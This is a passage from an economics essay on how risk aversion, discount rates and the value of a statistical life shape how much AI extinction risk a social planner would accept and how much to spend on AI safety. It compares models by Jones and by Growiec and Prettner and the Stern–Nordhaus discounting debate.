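| Survey, inequality over time | How people compare richer and poorer generations | 8.8 | 0.2% |

Better data could narrow the range in each row but could not determine which row a planner should use. Evidence from taxes and views on inequality seems relevant to dividing gains between generations, and evidence from insurance seems relevant to taking a gamble, but a decision about AI involves both.

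Experts do not agree on the value either. Groom and Maddison cite a survey of more than 200 specialists on discounting in which the median answer was 1, the value that Jones finds unappealing.

### Growiec and Prettner's planner

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) carries out a similar exercise with a wider range of catastrophes. It compares a world where humans stay in charge and consumption grows by 1.75% a year with one where AI takes over economic decisions and growth rises to between 5% and 40%. The AI may kill everyone immediately, kill everyone later, or create a danger that increases with consumption. The paper tries four values of γ (which it writes as θ) from 0.7 to 2, and discount rates from 0.2% to 5%.

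In their preferred case, with γ = 1.5, 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, the planner accepts an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28%. If extinction is certain but comes later, the planner accepts AI only if humanity has at least 196 years first. That minimum falls to 42 years at γ = 1 and 20 years at γ = 0.7. If the danger keeps rising with the logarithm of consumption, the planner in the preferred case never adopts the AI.

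Growiec and Prettner also calculate how much of its consumption society would give up every year to remove the danger. At γ = 1, it would give up 87.5% to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. They conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety and that their results are extremely sensitive to risk aversion.

The 0.28% is far below anything Jones finds at similar values of γ. The main reason is how the two models value life, rather than risk aversion. Jones adds a constant to utility so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption whatever γ is. Growiec and Prettner instead set utility to zero at a subsistence level of consumption and let γ determine utility above it. Their cutoffs imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the subsistence level, which seems to come from taking an American's annual consumption in dollars and setting subsistence at one dollar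 a year. At that multiple, the value of a year of life rises enormously with γ.

| γ | Implied value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Growiec and Prettner's cutoff | Cutoff if a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | About 430 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | About 47,000 | 0.001% | 8% |

The last column keeps their growth and discount rates and changes only the value of life. At γ = 1.5, the cutoff rises from 0.28% to 16%. Nobody behaves as if a year of life were worth 430 years of consumption, or about $20 million. Most of the planner's extreme caution therefore comes from a normalisation that gives life an unrealistic value, though γ still matters a lot once the value of life is fixed. This weakens the conclusion that the planner would reject any AI that is not almost completely safe. It weakens the result on safety spending less,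 because that result uses γ = 1, where the implied value of life is within a factor of two of Jones's.

Growiec and Prettner's use of γ assumes that an ordinary person's willingness to shift consumption over time also determines humanity's willingness to accept extinction. They warn that it is not obvious how the two are related, or how to combine people who differ, and they call the subject "uncharted territory". They suggest reading the cases with γ at or below 1 as partly reflecting who would really decide, perhaps a few political leaders and heads of AI companies with unusually little fear of the risk. On that reading, γ describes the decision-makers' attitude to risk rather than the planner's ethics.

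### Separating risk from time

Growiec and Prettner suggest that later work could use a formula that Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin published in 1989, and that Philippe Weil developed independently. It has one number for risk and another for time. A person first replaces the uncertain future with its certainty equivalent (CE), using γ. The person then combines that amount with this year's consumption, using a second curvature, σ, which describes only how much they dislike uneven consumption from year to year:

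value now = [(1 − β) × c^(1−σ) + β × CE^(1−σ)]^(1/(1−σ))

Here c is this year's consumption and β is the weight on the future. If σ equals γ, the formula ranks options the same way as the standard model. If γ is larger, the person dislikes gambles more than uneven consumption.

Economists had a practical reason to want separate numbers for the two kinds of aversion. Shares have earned much more than safe assets, and the standard model can explain the gap only if people are very averse to risk. But the same high γ would make people unwilling to save in a growing economy, so safe interest rates would have to be much higher than they are. With separate numbers, people in the model can be very cautious about risk and still be willing to save at low rates.

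The separation can matter for AI too. In Jones's base case, total welfare is 325 without AI and 341.7 with it. If the planner keeps γ = 2 for adding up welfare over time but is also cautious about gambling with the total, and so compares the square roots of the totals, the highest acceptable extinction risk falls from 4.9% to 2.5%. If the planner compares logarithms instead, extinction counts as infinitely bad, so no risk of it is acceptable.

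Savings data cannot help the planner choose between these options, and insurance data help little, because people buy insurance against losses such as a house fire, not against human extinction. In a companion paper, *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), Growiec and Prettner point out that a family can survive the death of one member by having children, while nothing offsets extinction. The Epstein–Zin formula allows a separate attitude to extinction, but someone still has to choose it.

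### Whether gambles reveal welfare

A well-known defence of using one γ for both risk and inequality comes from the economist John Harsanyi. In 1955 he proved that if individuals and society both follow expected utility when choosing under risk, and society is indifferent whenever everyone in it is, then social welfare must be a weighted sum of the utilities revealed by people's own risky choices. If his interpretation of this result is right, a planner who estimates γ from people's insurance choices has also learned how to weigh gains to the rich against gains to the poor.

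Amartya Sen objected in the 1970s that the utilities in Harsanyi's theorem are only numbers that economists construct to describe choices. A person who turns down a gamble may get little welfare from extra money, or may get plenty but dislike taking risks with it, and would make the same choices in either case. John Weymark set out the objection formally in 1991 and concluded that the theorem is a result about how to represent preferences, not a defence of utilitarianism.

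Suppose people's gambles over a year's consumption, including gambles with their lives, all fit the utility function in Jones's base case, u = 7 − 1/c. Their welfare might really be w = log(7c), which has no upper limit, with the people averse to risk in welfare itself. Since u = 7(1 − e^(−w)), the two descriptions predict exactly the same choices, including the same payments for safety. But a planner who added up w instead of u would accept an extinction risk of 58% for 10% growth, not 4.9%. Observing how these people gamble could not show which sum is right.

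Harsanyi's side can reasonably reply that a planner who adds up w would expose people to a risk they would refuse for themselves, which is an odd thing to do in the name of their welfare. The philosopher John Broome argued in *Weighing Goods* (1991) that amounts of welfare may have no definite meaning apart from how they weigh against each other, and that people do some of this weighing when they choose under risk. That makes u a reasonable choice, but the choice rests on an argument about what welfare is, which insurance data cannot settle.

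Even then, it is unclear whose attitude to risk the planner should adopt. *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* discusses the principle that people making choices for others should take account of their attitudes to risk and not simply impose their own. Most of the people extinction would affect have not been born yet, so nobody can observe how they insure or save.

Greater caution does not always favour avoiding extinction. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew argued in 2022 that respect for risk-averse attitudes pushes consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, towards preferring an early end to humanity, because a long future might go terribly wrong. This problem does not arise in Jones's model, where utility starts at 6 and only rises, or in Growiec and Prettner's, which assumes that utility is never negative. Extinction is the worst possible outcome in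 both models, so a higher γ makes the planner more careful to avoid it. If some futures with AI were worse than extinction, a very cautious planner might choose extinction to avoid them.

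## Discount rates taken from markets or chosen on ethical grounds

Curvature also helps determine how much a future dollar counts today, together with pure time preference, ρ, which economists and philosophers have debated for about a century. Most of the recent debate concerned climate change, where people pay the costs now and most of the benefits arrive after they have died. With AI, a planner who cares more about the future may accept less risk or much more, depending on what the AI does.

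### The Ramsey rule

A discount rate is the yearly percentage by which something counts for less because it comes later. Economists discount welfare at the rate of pure time preference and goods at the consumption discount rate. A planner can use the consumption discount rate to work out how many dollars' worth of goods next year would make up for losing a dollar's worth today.

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, connected the two rates in 1928. Suppose that ρ is 1%, γ is 2 and consumption grows by 2% a year. A dollar next year goes to someone who is 2% richer, so it adds about 4% less welfare than a dollar today. The planner takes off another 1% because the welfare comes a year later. A dollar next year is therefore worth about 95 cents now, and the planner will give up a dollar today only for an investment that returns about $1.05. Economists call the result the Ramsey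 rule:

consumption discount rate = ρ + γ × growth = 1% + 2 × 2% = 5%

One of the five percentage points comes from caring less about later welfare, and the other four come from expecting later people to be richer. If consumption were going to shrink by 1% a year, the rate would be 1% − 2%, or −1%, and the planner would value a dollar next year more than a dollar today.

Extinction takes away whole years of life, so Jones discounts utility rather than goods. Growth already enters his model through the utility curve, so using the 5% rate for goods as the time preference would count growth twice. In the base case, with births set aside, this mistake raises the cutoff for acceptable extinction risk only from 4.9% to 5.7% if AI just speeds up growth, but lowers it from 29% to 14% if AI also halves the death rate.

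### Stern against Nordhaus

In a chapter for the 1996 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, Kenneth Arrow and colleagues named the two main ways of choosing a discount rate. In the prescriptive approach, an economist decides on ethical grounds what ρ and γ ought to be, then combines them with a growth forecast to calculate the rate. In the descriptive approach, the economist starts from the returns people earn on their investments and picks values of ρ and γ that reproduce them.

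The best-known clash between the two approaches followed the Stern Review of 2006. Nicholas Stern and his team saw hardly any ethical justification for discounting the welfare of future generations, so they set pure time preference to zero and added 0.1% a year for the chance that humanity would die out from causes other than climate change. William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who built one of the first economic models of climate change, replied in *A Review of the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* (2007) that the resulting discount rate was far below what capital earns.

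| | Stern | Nordhaus |
|---|---|---|
| Time preference (ρ) | 0.1% a year | 1.5% a year |
| Utility curvature (γ) | 1 | 2 |
| Growth in consumption per person | About 1.3% a year | About 2% a year |
| Consumption discount rate | 1.4% a year | 5.5% a year |
| Value today of $1 trillion of damage in 100 years | About $250 billion | About $5 billion |

The Review's growth rate varied between scenarios, and with faster growth its discount rate comes to about 2%. Even so, the two sides valued the same damage a century away very differently. Martin Weitzman, a Harvard economist, preferred a "trio of twos", with 2% time preference, γ of 2 and 2% growth, which gives a discount rate of 6%.

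Nordhaus gets his 1.5% for ρ by subtracting γ times growth from a 5.5% return. A different γ would have given a different ρ, so an economist can match the market with different pairs of ρ and γ. In the AI model, these pairs lead to very different decisions.

| γ | ρ that fits a 5.5% return and 2% growth | Cutoff for 10% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5% | 22% |
| 2 | 1.5% | 5.2% |
| 2.5 | 0.5% | 2.4% |

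These cutoffs ignore births and use the base case's values for everything else. In a climate model with growth constant at 2%, the three pairs would give the same discount rate for goods. In the AI model, growth does not stay at 2%, and the planner compares whole lives as well as dollars. The return on capital therefore determines much less about AI than about climate policy.

### The case for using market rates

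The first argument for market rates is opportunity cost. Suppose a government can spend $1 billion on a project whose benefits grow at 1.4% a year, or invest it in capital that earns 5.5%. After a century, the project would be worth about $4 billion and the capital about $211 billion. People living then would prefer the capital. On this argument, a low discount rate harms the people it is meant to help, because it leads governments to choose investments with lower returns.

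The opportunity-cost argument for market rates assumes that somebody makes the other investment and leaves it alone for a hundred years. A government that turns down a climate project and cuts taxes instead has not set up a fund for future generations. The problem is worse for AI, because a fund can compensate people who inherit a warmer planet but is useless if humanity is extinct. Opportunity cost still matters for smaller questions, such as which kind of safety research to fund.

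Nordhaus also objected to economists imposing their own ethics. He accused Stern's team of taking the viewpoint of a world planner, and compared this to the attitudes of the British Empire. In his view, interest rates reflect the choices of millions of people, and an economist has no special authority to overrule them. He claimed only that his rate described the economy in which governments would have to carry out the policy, not that the existing distribution of income between generations was fair.

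Defenders of market rates can also point to strange consequences of choosing rates on ethical grounds. Dasgupta showed that in a simple economy where investment returns 4% a year, Stern's values of ρ and γ would require people to save 97.5% of everything they produce, far more than any society has saved. Defenders of the Review answered that the figure depends on leaving out technical progress, which makes later generations richer whether or not anyone saves. Dasgupta suggested raising γ, so that the planner would ask less of a poorer generation to benefit a richer one. With γ at 3, the required saving rate in his example falls to about a third of output. Dasgupta, too, was using the saving rate to test an ethical judgment, so his example does not really support leaving ethics to the market.

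### The case against

People born in 2150 cannot lend or borrow today, so market interest rates reflect only the wishes of people alive now, and those with the most money affect the rates most. This matters in Jones's base case, where 37% of the weight the planner gives to all future years falls on years more than half a century away.

Savers also face a different decision from the planner's. A 40-year-old saving for a pension is choosing between her own consumption now and at 70. She may be impatient and still think that her great-grandchildren matter as much as she does. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that a person can rationally care less about their own distant future because the psychological connections between their present and later selves weaken with time. That reason does not apply to other people, who were never connected to the saver in this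 way.

Ramsey thought impatience came from a weak imagination. He called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible", though he included a discount rate in some of his calculations. If he was right about the cause, basing public policy on people's impatience would repeat a mistake. Someone who generally defers to people's choices might reply that governments shouldn't correct every mistake, but that reply is more convincing when people bear the consequences themselves.

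There is also no single market rate. Shares have historically returned several percentage points a year more than safe government bonds, largely because they are riskier. Market data alone don't determine which return is the right comparison for a project whose benefits are uncertain and far away, so an economist who follows the descriptive approach has to make that judgment.

These objections do not show that the right ρ is zero. The deference argument still works for AI's effects on people now alive, who save and can be asked what they want, but it is much weaker for effects on people born later.

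### What experts recommend

Moritz Drupp and colleagues (2018), in *Discounting Disentangled*, surveyed more than 200 economists who had published on discounting. Besides the median γ of 1, the survey found a median rate of pure time preference of 0.5% a year, with an average of 1.1% and a most common answer of zero. The median overall discount rate was 2%, which more than three quarters of the respondents found acceptable. On average, they thought ethical considerations should carry somewhat more weight than market evidence. Most respondents recommended a rate different from the one the Ramsey rule would give using their own answers.

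Many who agree on 2% therefore disagree about why. Frikk Nesje and colleagues put similar questions to philosophers in *Philosophers and Economists Agree on Climate Policy Paths but for Different Reasons* (2023). The philosophers supported climate policies close to those the economists supported, but for different reasons.

Agreement on the overall discount rate may be enough for climate policy, but the AI model requires separate values for ρ and γ. With births set aside and γ kept at 2, the economists' median ρ of 0.5% gives a cutoff of 4.3% if AI only speeds up growth and 37% if it also halves the death rate. Their most common answer, zero, gives 3.5% and 52%. Averaging their answers would produce one number, but whether ethical views should be averaged is a separate question. Governments also publish official discount rates, which combine market evidence and ethical judgment in their own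 ways.

### Patience in the AI model

In Jones's simpler model, the planner chooses how long to run the AI, all the growth and risk arrive at once, and survivors then enjoy the same consumption forever. The value of that endless future is one year's utility divided by ρ, the rate of time preference. Both the gain from growth and the loss from extinction are divided by ρ, so ρ cancels out. At γ = 2 and a 1% yearly risk, a planner with a time preference of 0.1% and one with 5% would both run the AI for four and a half years.

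In the fuller model, where growth takes time, ρ does matter. The table below changes only the gap between ρ and the birth rate.

| ρ minus the birth rate | Cutoff, 10% growth | Cutoff, 10% growth and death rate halved |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 5.7% | 15% |
| 1% (base case) | 4.9% | 29% |
| 0% | 3.5% | 52% |

If AI only makes people richer, a more patient planner accepts less risk. Without AI, growth of 2% a year would make people about 7.4 times as rich after 100 years. With AI, growth of 10% would do so in 20 years. But γ = 2 puts a ceiling on utility, so getting rich sooner matters less as time passes. A year of life is about 8% better with AI than without it 20 years after adoption, but only about 2% better after 100 years. A patient planner gives more weight to the distant years, when AI adds little and extinction would still destroy all their value.

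The 5.7% in the first row is about the highest cutoff that any discount rate can produce in this example. A planner with an even higher discount rate accepts less risk, because the gains from faster growth take time to build up and this planner gives little weight to the later years when they are large. Discounting therefore has a much smaller effect here than curvature, which moved the same cutoff between 1.9% and 35%.

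The pattern reverses when AI lengthens lives, because that benefit grows over time. If the death rate falls from 1% to 0.5%, the population is 10% larger than it would otherwise be after 20 years, 65% larger after 100 and 2.7 times as large after 200. A patient planner gives those later years a lot of weight. The cutoff is then roughly one minus the ratio of the effective discount rates with and without AI. In the base case these rates are 1.5% and 2%, which gives a cutoff of 25%, and faster growth raises it to 29%. With ρ equal to the birth rate, the rates are 0.5% and 1%, which gives 50%.

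Jones takes this further in a table that sets ρ minus the birth rate at −0.45%. This negative value could describe a planner with a time preference of 0.55% in a population with a 1% birth rate, so it does not mean that the planner prefers later welfare to earlier welfare. The table covers the singularity case, where consumption becomes infinite at once. At γ = 2, the change lowers the cutoff, which is the highest extinction risk the planner would accept, from 7.1% to 3.1% if the death rate stays the same, but raises it from 30.4% to 91.2% if AI halves the death rate. At γ = 3, with the death rate halved, the cutoff rises from 26.9% to 91.0%, so even a very risk-averse planner would accept a nine-in-ten chance of extinction.

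He explains that with so little discounting, the effective rate is only 0.05% with AI, against 0.55% without it. Total welfare in the AI future is then about eleven times as large, and it would become infinite if the effective rate fell to zero. The 91% figure therefore comes from a case close to where welfare becomes infinite. It also depends on a permanent drop of half a percentage point in the death rate, and on including the extra people who are alive as a result, which is a choice about whose welfare counts rather than about time.

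In climate economics, a lower ρ nearly always supports more action. With AI, the effect of a lower ρ depends on a medical forecast. If AI only speeds up growth, a lower ρ can turn adoption into rejection. But if the planner puts the risk at 20% and expects the death rate to halve, the lowest discount rate leads to adoption and the highest to rejection. Two people could agree that future generations matter as much as the present one and still disagree about AI, because only one of them expects it to cure cancer.

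### Extinction risk inside the discount rate

Stern's 0.1% a year is an estimate of the risk that humanity dies out, and it implies a chance of about 9.5% that this happens within a century. It discounts future welfare only because that future might not happen, which matters even to someone who cares equally about everybody who will live. This part of the discount rate is a factual claim, although in practice it is very hard to check.

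For climate policy, it makes little difference whether an economist labels the 0.1% as time preference or as risk. But an economic model of AI catastrophe already includes the probability that AI kills everyone, so if the hazard in ρ also includes AI, the planner counts the same danger twice. If the hazard covers only nuclear war, pandemics and asteroids, it belongs in the model, but the economist should ask whether AI would change it.

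Small changes in this hazard have large effects. If the base case's 2% effective rate includes a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction from other causes, and AI eliminates that chance, for instance by preventing pandemics, the cutoff rises from 4.9% to 9.7%. If AI instead leaves those dangers in place and adds a lasting extinction risk of 0.1% a year, on top of the one-time risk at adoption, the cutoff falls almost to zero. The added yearly risk cancels nearly all the benefit of growing five times as fast. Jones gives no source for his 1% and doesn't say whether it includes a hazard of this kind, so readers cannot tell how much of it is an ethical judgment and how much is a forecast.

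Ordinary deaths can cause the same confusion. People who don't buy annuities are less willing to save because they may die before they can spend the money. A time preference inferred from their behaviour may therefore already include their chance of dying, in which case the effective rate R counts the death rate twice. If one percentage point of Nordhaus's 1.5% were really mortality, the cutoff in the base case with his ρ would be 4.3% instead of 5.2%. With a halved death rate, it would be 37% instead of 25%.

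### Interest rates that already reflect AI

The descriptive approach has a further problem when the decision concerns AI, because market rates may already reflect savers' expectations about AI. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that expecting either explosive growth or extinction would raise real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. People who expect to be much richer, or to die soon, have less reason to save, and when fewer people want to lend, borrowers have to pay more.

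They use the Ramsey rule to show how large the effect could be. With γ = 1 and ρ = 1%, consumption growth of 1% a year implies a real interest rate of 2%, close to normal for rich countries. Growth of 30%, their threshold for transformative AI, implies a rate of 31%, or 61% if γ = 2. The yearly chance of extinction is added to ρ, so savers who saw a 5% yearly risk of everyone dying would demand a rate about five percentage points higher.

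Suppose that savers have a ρ of 1% and a γ of 2. Because of AI, they expect growth of 3% a year instead of 2%, and see a 1% yearly chance of extinction. The interest rate is then 1% + 1% + 2 × 3%, or 8%. An economist who assumes the usual 2% growth and no extinction risk will subtract 2 × 2%, or 4%, and conclude that ρ is 4%, mistaking the savers' fear of extinction for a lack of concern for the future. With that ρ, the economist's planner would accept a risk of at most 15% in exchange for faster growth and longer lives, compared with 29% at a ρ of 1%.

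Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted in their original Effective Altruism Forum post that real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or markets were badly underestimating it. If they are right, expectations about AI have so far had little effect on interest rates, and an economist could use past rates with little distortion. The distortion would grow as more investors came to believe in transformative AI.

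The evidence that interest rates follow growth expectations is reasonably good but noisy. Chow and colleagues combine growth forecasts for 89 countries with yields on inflation-linked bonds, which measure real rates directly. When they compare changes over time, a one-point rise in expected growth goes with a rise in real rates of about half a point on average, but growth expectations explain only a small part of the movement in rates. If the simple Ramsey rule held, this result would imply a γ of about 0.5, though they warn against relying on the exact figure. The value matters here because with a γ of 0.5, the planner in Jones's base case would accept any extinction risk short of certainty in return for 10% growth.

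Some evidence suggests that people invest less in their future when they expect to die sooner. In Malawi, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their life expectancy. In the United States, people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life considerably, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies concern individual deaths, and it is much less certain that a belief in human extinction would affect a whole economy's saving in the same way.

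*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields on long-term US government bonds fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and were still lower about six weeks later. The falls were clearest around the 17 releases after which forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected general AI sooner. The simple theory implies that yields should have risen if investors saw faster AI progress as a sign of either explosive growth or doom.

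Under the Ramsey rule with γ = 2, the average release corresponds to a fall of 0.049 percentage points a year in expected consumption growth, or a fall of 0.098 points in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome. The second number is twice the first because the rule multiplies growth by γ. The extreme outcome could be extinction or a world of such plenty that money no longer matters, since the bond is worthless to investors in both. Andrews and Farboodi find these effects surprisingly large and consider several other explanations, such as that gains from AI might go mainly to wealthy people who save a lot, or that better growth prospects might make US government debt safer. They cannot tell from their data which explanation is right.

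Economic theory doesn't settle the direction either. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, found that interest rates could rise well before transformative AI arrives, because households would compete for the wealth that later gives them control of automated labour. In a later model by Maresca, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the safe interest rate falls almost to zero even though growth rises from 2% to 11%. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that rates need not rise if new kinds of goods keep people wanting more, if people care only about how they compare with their neighbours, or if AI makes the future much more uncertain. According to Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), Federal Reserve policymakers are also debating how AI will affect interest rates.

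An economist who wants to take ρ from current interest rates must therefore first know what savers expect from AI and which of these theories is correct. Rates from before 2022 would avoid most of this difficulty, but savers then mostly expected humanity to survive and the economy to grow at a normal pace. The economist would still have to explain why savers' impatience about their own retirement should guide a decision about extinction.

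## Whether individual choices about risk can price the death of everyone

The value of a year of life, v, also comes from choices people make for themselves, in this case about their own safety. Jones's planner uses it to value the deaths of everyone at once.

### How economists estimate the value of a life

Estimates of the value of a statistical life (VSL) often concern cuts of about 1 in 10,000 in a person's yearly risk of death. Shulman and Thornley describe two methods in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* Economists can ask people what they would pay for such a cut, or they can observe what people spend on bike helmets and smoke alarms and how much more employers pay for risky work such as servicing nuclear reactors. US agencies rely mainly on wage studies, which compare pay in safer and more dangerous jobs and try to adjust for other differences between them.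 European agencies tend to use surveys. Wage studies can mislead if workers misjudge the danger, and they can understate the pay most people would want if the workers who mind danger least take the dangerous jobs.

Governments use the VSL to judge whether a safety rule is worth its cost. The newsletter Platypus Economics gives the example of airbags, which cost Americans about $6 billion a year and save about 5,000 lives, or $1.2 million per life. At a VSL of $10 million, those lives are worth about $50 billion, so airbags are well worth their cost.

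Jones's v of 6 comes from a VSL of about $10 million. The table shows how the cutoff changes with v when γ is 2 and the other inputs keep their base values.

| Value of a year of life (v) | VSL it corresponds to | Cutoff, 10% growth | Cutoff, 10% growth and death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | About $5 million | 8.7% | 32% |
| 6 | About $10 million | 4.9% | 29% |
| 60 | About $100 million | 0.55% | 25% |

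Faster growth adds 16.7 units of welfare at every value of v. A higher v raises only the total that extinction would destroy, from 192 units at v = 3 to 3,042 at v = 60. If AI also halves the death rate, v hardly matters, because a higher v makes the extra years of life more valuable as well as the years at risk. Someone who thinks $10 million is far too little for a human life should therefore be much more cautious about an AI that only makes people richer, but only slightly more cautious about one that cures diseases.

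### Jones's spending model

In his 2025 paper, Jones takes it for granted that people will build advanced AI and asks how much they should spend on making it safer. His formula multiplies three factors:

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Here s is the share of income that goes to safety. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the extinction risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is the VSL measured in years of consumption, so a VSL of $10 million divided by annual consumption of $56,000 gives about 180. With cautious guesses of 0.01 for effectiveness and 1% for the risk, the product of the three is 0.018, so people should spend about 1.8% of GDP.

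In the full model, the effectiveness of spending changes with the amount spent. The baseline assumes a 1% risk of extinction ten years from now, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending one year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The baseline also sets γ to 2 and is selfish, with no weight on future generations. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. The figure falls to 8.3% if the VSL is $5 million instead of $10 million, or if the risk is halved and the VSL stays the same, because the model multiplies the two. A reader who sees only the spending figure therefore can't tell whether an economist thinks the risk is smaller or puts a lower value on life.

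γ matters much less here than in the cutoff model. Solving Jones's equation with γ = 1 gives 18% of GDP, and with γ = 3 it gives 14%. The model fixes the value of people's remaining lives directly, so it doesn't need γ to work out how good life would be for people thousands of times richer.

Jones also solved the model for 10 million random combinations of inputs, with the risk anywhere from 0% to 2% and the VSL from $5 million to $15 million. The best level of spending averages 8.1% of GDP. In 33.1% of the runs the best policy is to spend nothing, because the risk is very small or money does little to reduce it. All the runs use the same γ and discount rate.

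The 15.8% figure looks wrong given the VSL behind it. In the baseline, spending a year's GDP, about $85,000 per person, lowers the risk of extinction by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth $25,000 per person at $10 million per life. Even the first dollars, which reduce the risk most, return only about 40 cents each, so a planner with this VSL should spend nothing. The likely cause is a mismatch of units. Jones measures the value of life in years of consumption, but his equation seems to count only one year of spending on a policy that lasts ten. Counting all ten years gives no spending at a 1% risk, 8.3% of GDP at a 5% risk and 15.8% at a 10% risk. Most of the simulated runs would also give zero spending.

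The case for spending more on safety does not depend on this model. Shulman and Thornley consider measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost the US less than $400 billion over a decade. They assume that the measures would lower the chance of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points, which would save an expected 181,500 American lives. At $7 million per life, and after discounting at 7% a year for ten years, the benefit is $646 billion, about 80% of which goes to Americans already alive. Shulman and Thornley value life much as Jones does, but they assume about twenty times as much risk reduction per dollar as Jones's baseline does, if GDP there means American GDP. How much risk a dollar can remove is a factual question, and neither side has much evidence on it.

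### From small risks to large ones

The rate at which people trade money against risk changes as the risk grows, so a VSL of $10 million does not mean that a person would die for $10 million. Suppose that a person consumes today's average amount every year and has the utility curve from Jones's base case, 7 − 1/c. The table shows the share of yearly consumption that this person would trade, for life, against a single risk of death.

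| Risk of death | VSL scaled up in a straight line | Would pay to avoid the risk | Would want for taking the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.06% | 0.06% | 0.06% |
| 1% | 6% | 5.7% | 6.5% |
| 10% | 60% | 38% | 200% |
| 15% | 90% | 47% | No amount is enough |

The three methods agree for small risks but differ widely at 10%. At 15%, no amount of money would compensate a person with γ = 2, because that value puts a ceiling on utility. With γ = 1, the person would accept the 15% risk in return for 2.9 times their current consumption. With either value, they would ask for the same extra pay to do a slightly dangerous job, so economists cannot infer from wage data which value is correct.

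Jones uses the VSL only to set the level of utility at today's consumption, rather than scaling it linearly. The utility curve then determines how the planner weighs larger risks. The usual defence of the VSL is that it respects the trade-offs people make themselves, but this applies only to the first row of the table, and perhaps the second. For the remaining rows, the answer depends on γ and on the assumption that people should multiply welfare by probability even when the probability is large.

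Extrapolation can also fail for very small risks. The American judge Richard Posner, in his 2004 book on catastrophes, lowered the value of a life for tiny probabilities because people may ask for disproportionately little to accept them. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law article about lawsuits to stop a particle collider, replies that a life is worth the same however likely its loss, so people who ask for too little are irrational about risk. The article multiplies an unadjusted $5 million by six billion people to get a loss from extinction of $30 quadrillion, before counting any future years. But if people's choices about risk are irrational, their wages are a poor guide to what a life is worth, and the $5 million needs some other justification.

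How far an economist must extrapolate from VSL studies depends on the decision. Shulman and Thornley's safety measures would lower each American's risk of death by about 1 in 1,800, not far from the 1 in 10,000 that those studies often use. Jones's cutoff of 4.9% is about 490 times that 1 in 10,000. The VSL is therefore much better evidence about whether to pay for safety measures than about whether to accept the risks of AI.

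### Deaths that leave other people alive

A miner who takes a dangerous job for higher pay can expect that if he dies, his children will grow up and his town will carry on. His wage shows how much he must be paid to accept a risk to himself under those conditions. It doesn't show what he would pay to prevent a disaster that also killed his children and ended the town. Jones's slides explicitly treat the two kinds of risk alike, since a person may die of cancer or of AI and only the total risk matters. This fairly describes someone who cares only about their own survival.

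Jones and others defend the VSL as a lower bound because it counts only the value people put on their own lives, and any concern for other people or for humanity's future makes extinction worse. Jones concludes that the selfish value alone justifies large spending, and Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should do much more even if future generations do not matter. Most people probably care whether humanity continues. In Coleman, Caviola and colleagues' *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, participants preferred a humanity of 1 million people at a time lasting 300,000 years to a larger one that ended sooner, which suggests they value continuation apart from people's welfare.

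A lower bound on the value of life can show that a safety measure is worth its cost, but not that a gamble is acceptable. If extinction is worse than the model assumes, the true cutoff for acceptable risk is below 4.9%. A planner who puts the risk at 10% can therefore reject the AI with some confidence, but one who puts it at 3% cannot conclude that the AI is worth adopting, because the true cutoff might be 2%.

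### Rich and poor lives

People pay more for safety as they get richer, so a VSL taken from each person's own choices makes rich people's lives count for more. In Jones's base case, a person who consumes twice the average would pay about $1 million for a year of life, and a person who consumes half the average would pay about $50,000. If a government used these figures, it would value one year of the richer person's life as much as 21 years of the poorer person's.

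Governments usually apply one average value of a statistical life to all their citizens. This treats citizens equally, but it overrides the individual trade-offs that governments claim to respect. Defenders can reply that the average still keeps total spending in line with what the country as a whole would pay. In a catastrophe that kills everyone, valuing some lives more than others would no longer affect who is saved, but the average still depends on whose choices went into it. An average based on American wages is much higher than one based on wages worldwide.

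Jones's planner adds up utility, not dollars, so the inequality is much smaller. A year of life counts as 6.5 for the richer person and 5 for the poorer one. But the curve gives strange results for much poorer people. Utility falls to zero at a seventh of average American consumption, or about $5,700 a year, and below this level being alive counts as worse than being dead. A large part of the world's population lives on less than that. Jones notes, following the economist Sherwin Rosen, that a year of life should be worth at least the year's consumption, since anyone would give up that consumption to have the year. In the base case, this condition fails for anyone consuming less than about $11,400 a year.

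These cases do not arise when Jones calculates the cutoff, because everyone in the model consumes the American average. A planner for the whole world would need a different curve for poor people, or a different γ, and could not estimate either from US wages.

### Consumers and citizens

The philosopher Mark Sagoff argued in *The Economy of the Earth* (1988) that people apply different standards as citizens than as consumers. He described students who would happily have skied at a resort that Disney planned for Mineral King, a valley in California, but opposed building it. Their willingness to buy lift tickets did not show that they approved of the resort. Likewise, a worker's pay for a dangerous job may be weak evidence of whether he thinks a government should take chances with everybody's life.

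In the 1960s the economists Stephen Marglin and Amartya Sen argued that a person might refuse to save more for future generations when acting alone, because one contribution hardly matters, and still vote for a law that made everyone save more. Sen later criticised economists for assuming that a single ranking of options could describe a person's choices, interests and moral views.

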